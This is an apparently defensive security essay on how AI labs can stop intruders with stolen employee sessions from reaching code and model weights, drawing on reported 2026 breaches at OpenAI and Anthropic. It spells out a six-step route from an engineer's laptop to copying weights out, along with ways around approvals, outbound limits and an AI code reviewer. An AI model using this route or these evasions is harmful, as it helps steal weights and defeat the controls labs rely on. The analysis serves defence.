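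A demonstration at OpenAI comes closer to a replayed session. In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used a malicious image to break into the server behind OpenAI's community forum. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they then used a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on to take over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. The researchers used one employee's Codex account, which was connected to GitHub, to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository, and then stopped. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report.

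Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* says the researchers used session tokens taken from the forum server. If so, they replayed sessions without touching an employee's laptop. Hardware keys would probably not have helped, because the researchers bypassed the sign-in page. Antivirus software on employees' computers would have had nothing to detect.

### From the laptop to the model weights

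No public case covers the whole route from an engineer's laptop to a lab's model weights, so the following path is pieced together from steps that intruders have used elsewhere.

1. The intruder takes a session or token from the engineer's laptop.
2. With the identity provider's cookie, the intruder opens the lab's other applications.
3. In the code repository, the intruder reads source code, looks for secrets and submits a malicious change.
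4. The build system runs the changed code, which can read the credentials stored there.
5. One of those credentials opens the cluster, the linked computers on which the lab trains and runs its models.
6. The intruder finds the weights and copies them out of the lab's network.

An intruder at the password-manager company 1Password completed the middle steps of this route in November 2026. *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the intruder used an employee's GitHub account to read source code and push malicious code to backend services. That code then downloaded customers' account records. The intruder also got into the build system. 1Password revoked a stolen token but has not said how the intruder got into the account.

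An engineer who works on the cluster every day may have a cluster credential on her laptop, which would let the intruder skip straight to step 5.

The table shows where each control would break the path, assuming the intruder starts with a browser session.

| Control | One-off copy | Repeat theft | Operating through the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key at sign-in | No break; the session is already open | No break | No break |
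| Device binding for every application | Breaks at steps 1 to 3, within minutes | No break while the malware stays | No break |
| 12-hour sessions | Break at steps 2 or 3 if the intruder is slow | No break | No break |
| Touch of a key for each cluster credential | Breaks at step 5 | Breaks at step 5, unless the malware copies a credential the engineer has just created | At most one credential per touch |
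| Second person approves code changes and access to weights | Breaks at steps 4 and 6 | Breaks at steps 4 and 6 | Breaks at steps 4 and 6, unless a colleague approves or the engineer already has approved access |
| Limit on outbound data | Slows step 6 | Slows step 6 | Slows step 6 |

None of these controls reliably stops an intruder working through the engineer's laptop from reading source code at step 3, because the engineer needs to read it there. How much the intruder can read depends on how the lab divides its code. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for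 them. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights.

### A second person's approval

A stolen session gives an intruder one engineer's authority, so a rule that requires two people can stop them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a rule for model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period.

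Suppose the engineer asks for an hour's access to the weights to run a test. An intruder with a copy of her session could not make that request from another country, because the request needs her key. An intruder operating through her laptop could substitute a request to copy the weights to an unfamiliar machine, then wait for her to touch the key. But the substituted request then appears on a colleague's laptop, where the intruder can't change what the screen shows, and the colleague can phone her to ask why she wants the copy.

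This check depends on the colleague paying attention. In Google's 2018 data, targeted attackers got past about one phone prompt in ten. If colleagues approved false requests at the same rate, an intruder who tried seven colleagues would have a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁷). This calculation assumes that each colleague decides independently and that nobody reports a suspicious request. But a lab can send every refusal to its security team, so that the first failed attempt starts an investigation.

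The intruder may also wait for a genuine approval. Once the colleague has approved a test, malware on the engineer's laptop can use the same hour of access to start copying the weights. The lab can reduce this risk by approving one job on one machine instead of an hour of general access. The malware then can't use the approval to read the weights from somewhere else.

Code changes need a second person too, because an intruder who can alter the programs that handle the weights may not need to request access to the weights. For repositories that contain weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, names the teams responsible for critical parts, and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically. Signatures alone won't stop malware that can use the engineer's signing key, but a reviewer might catch the malicious change, provided the approval covers the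 exact version the reviewer read and lapses if anyone edits it.

At 1Password, a review of this kind could have caught the malicious code before it reached the backend services. Help Net Security does not say whether the company required one or whether the intruder bypassed it.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are very large, which gives a lab an advantage that CircleCI did not have, since an intruder can copy customers' keys and tokens in seconds. Anthropic has begun restricting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It expects the limit will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for an intruder to copy the weights out before anyone notices, even if the intruder has compromised much of its network.

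The time needed to transfer the weights out is their size divided by the outbound transfer speed. The table uses illustrative figures for a one-terabyte model. Anthropic has not published its own figures.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

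The limit has to be low enough that an intruder can't copy the weights before the lab notices. At CircleCI, ten days passed between the intruder's first recorded access and the customer's report. With a limit of one megabyte a second, an intruder would have copied about 86 per cent of the weights in that time. The attackers at Safe{Wallet}, whom the company identified as North Korean, had 16 days, which would have been enough to copy all the weights at that rate. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, both would have fallen far short of a full copy.

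An outbound limit also makes a single approval less useful to the intruder. At one megabyte a second, only 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.36 per cent of the weights, could leave during the engineer's approved hour. The intruder would need about 278 such hours to take all of them. The intruder might instead use the approved hour to copy the weights to another machine inside the lab and send them out slowly later, so the lab also has to restrict internal copies.

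A limit on each machine is much weaker than a limit on the whole system. If 20 machines can each send one megabyte a second, together they can send a terabyte in 14 hours. An intruder can also shrink the weights first by storing each number less precisely, and halving their size would halve the time.

A lab can't block all outgoing data, because its models have to answer customers. If a lab sends out four terabytes of text a day, an intruder who could hide weights in 1 per cent of that traffic would move 40 gigabytes a day and take 25 days to steal one terabyte. That is slow enough to give the security team a chance to catch the theft, but only if the team can distinguish a model's answers from pieces of its weights.

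Limits on outbound transfer speed do little to protect source code or research notes. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-gigabyte repository would take 17 minutes, and documents would take less. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI research, according to The Indian Express. No practical speed limit would have delayed the transfer of files that size for long.

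### What the labs have published

Anthropic has published the most detailed list. Besides two-person approval and outbound limits, it includes hardware keys for staff, checks on employees' devices, session timeouts and a system that blocks unapproved programs on company computers. Anthropic puts the total at more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

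The list of approved programs would probably have blocked PTX.app, the malware at CircleCI, because no company would have approved it. It might not have stopped the TanStack malware, since a malicious package runs inside a tool that developers are allowed to use. Anthropic claims only that the list and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware".

Anthropic does not say how long its sessions last, so the timeout could be 15 minutes or 30 days. Its 2025 list predates the release of DBSC in Chrome and does not mention binding sessions to devices. The company also acknowledged that it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and an intruder needs only one exception that covers the engineer whose laptop is infected.

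OpenAI's statement on the TanStack attack describes tighter protection for build credentials and checks on where new packages come from, but doesn't mention staff hardware keys, session lengths or second-person approval. In 2024 the company said it required several people to approve access to weights in its research systems, and blocked outbound traffic from those systems except to listed destinations. Unlike Anthropic's speed limit, the list stops an intruder from sending weights to an unlisted server, but it may not help if the intruder can get an account at a listed one.

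One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and come away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, but spending or staffing figures would not show whether a stolen session still works after a day.

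Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability a model might develop, but the 2025 versions don't specify how long a researcher's session lasts or who must approve a copy of the weights. Google has said more about security rules for its staff in general, including that they must use hardware keys.

### Agents that cannot touch a key

AI agents at these labs read code, run tests and propose changes, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. An agent can't touch a hardware key, so it needs a credential that works without one. If it uses the engineer's access, anyone who takes over that account can use the agent to reach everything the engineer can, as happened in the Hacktron demonstration. Plumb (2026) warns in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that agents can have broad and persistent access, and that keeping many projects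 in one repository does not isolate them from each other as separate repositories would.

It is safer to give the agent its own narrow credential. Suppose the engineer touches her security key at 18:00 to approve an overnight job. The agent receives a token that lets it read one project and propose changes to it until 06:00. The lab binds the token to the agent's machine, with a method such as DPoP or mutual TLS, so a copy fails elsewhere. An intruder who controls that machine can still use the token, but only on that project and for at most 12 hours. Any action that would merge code, deploy it or access the model weights waits until people can approve it in the morning.

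This slows the work down. An agent that unexpectedly needs the cluster at midnight has to stop, and the engineer may be tempted to give the next agent wider access. If she had to approve each step, twenty agents making five requests a day each would need 100 touches a day, and she would soon stop reading the requests. Approving whole jobs, with limits the agent can't change, keeps the number of approvals manageable.

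Agents also make intruders harder to spot. A sudden burst of downloads is unusual for a person, but an agent may read thousands of files during an ordinary task. The code service therefore needs to compare what an agent reads with the task it is doing.

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but an AI reviewer is a weak substitute for a second person when a change could expose the weights. An intruder with access to the same model could privately test malicious changes on it until one passed, which is much harder to do with a colleague.

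### Entry through a supplier's engineer

A lab can require hardware keys, device binding and second-person approval for its own staff, but those checks don't apply to a session stolen from an engineer at a supplier. The intruder starts with whatever the lab has given the supplier. If a build service stores a permanent key to the lab's cluster, someone who breaks into the build service starts at step 5. The intruder at Vercel reached customers' secrets in a similar way.

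Temporary credentials help less here if the intruder is still inside the build service and can start a build that receives new ones. The stronger protection is to give the build service no route to the weights and have the lab's own staff approve each release on the lab's own systems.

Anthropic says that partners running its models must have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person and approval for access to model deployments. This requirement covers the suppliers closest to the model weights, but a lab also depends on companies that provide payroll, sales and messaging software. In 2026, two outside teams reached labs through ordinary products like these. Hacktron got in through forum software, and a security company called Cathedral got in through business software at Anthropic.

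TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers failed to break into Anthropic for several days, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic said the intrusion affected a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and did not reach source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day.

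Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in their own version; Cathedral, for example, sells security services. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, said Anthropic could have done much better.

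Infobae argues that each lab has two parts, one that closely guards its models and another that runs on ordinary office software, and that the protections around the models stopped the 2026 intrusions. The first claim seems right, but the second goes further than the evidence, because Hacktron stopped after proposing one change and neither team is reported to have tried to take model weights. These cases show that outsiders can get into a lab's office systems, but they hardly tested the protections around its models.

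A lab's office systems may still help an intruder reach the model weights. The intruder who broke into Cloudflare in 2023 searched the company's wiki for secrets. An intruder who read a lab's Slack messages could learn which engineers can approve access to the weights and what a believable request looks like.

### Criminals and states

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts defences into five security levels (SL) by the attackers they should stop. These levels give a common scale for labs' security claims.

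| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would require government help. Anthropic's 2025 standard most closely matches SL3. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without choosing a target, but excludes states that target Anthropic specifically. The Axios attack on OpenAI's build system shows that even an untargeted attack by a state-backed group can get deep into a lab's systems.

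Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025 by excluding all "sophisticated insiders", which it defines to include anyone who has continuous access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers a criminal who controls such an employee's laptop, even though that criminal has much of the access of an excluded insider. Two-person approval should help against both the criminal and the insider. But if a lab has not designed its other defences to stop a dishonest engineer, they may also fail when an honest engineer has malware on her laptop.

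Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 to separate the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry needs, partly because it may be unable to meet the highest security levels by itself.

The controls are most clearly useful against criminals. Buyers of stolen sessions will pay almost nothing for short-lived ones. An intruder who can't use a copied token has to keep malware running on the engineer's laptop, wait for her to touch her security key and get past a colleague's review. Each step takes time and gives the lab another chance to notice. A criminal who only wants something to sell will usually find an easier victim.

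A state that wants a particular lab's weights won't settle for an easier target. It can pay people to watch an infected laptop for months and act only when the engineer does. It can also try to recruit an employee or break into a supplier. Against such an attacker, device binding and short sessions mainly remove the easy options. Approval by a second person and outbound limits do more, because they still apply after the state has taken full control of the laptop. These two controls protect the weights much better than the source code, which a patient intruder can read as the engineer works on it.

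How well these controls protect the weights depends on numbers that labs have not published, above all how fast data can leave and how quickly the security team finds an intruder. A lab could measure detection time by hiring specialists to take over a consenting engineer's laptop and counting the days until somebody notices. Anthropic already runs simulated attacks but did not include results of this kind in its 2025 account.

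RAND's scale also assumes that the more difficult attacks are largely beyond ordinary criminals, but AI may be making that less true. Hacktron's three researchers got from OpenAI's forum to its internal code in less than 72 hours and, according to Infobae, spent less than $3,000 on AI. They had permission to use a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking, which criminals would find harder to get. But if criminals can get a similarly capable model without those restrictions, a lab that protects only its own engineers' sessions will leave the route through its suppliers open to criminals as well as states.
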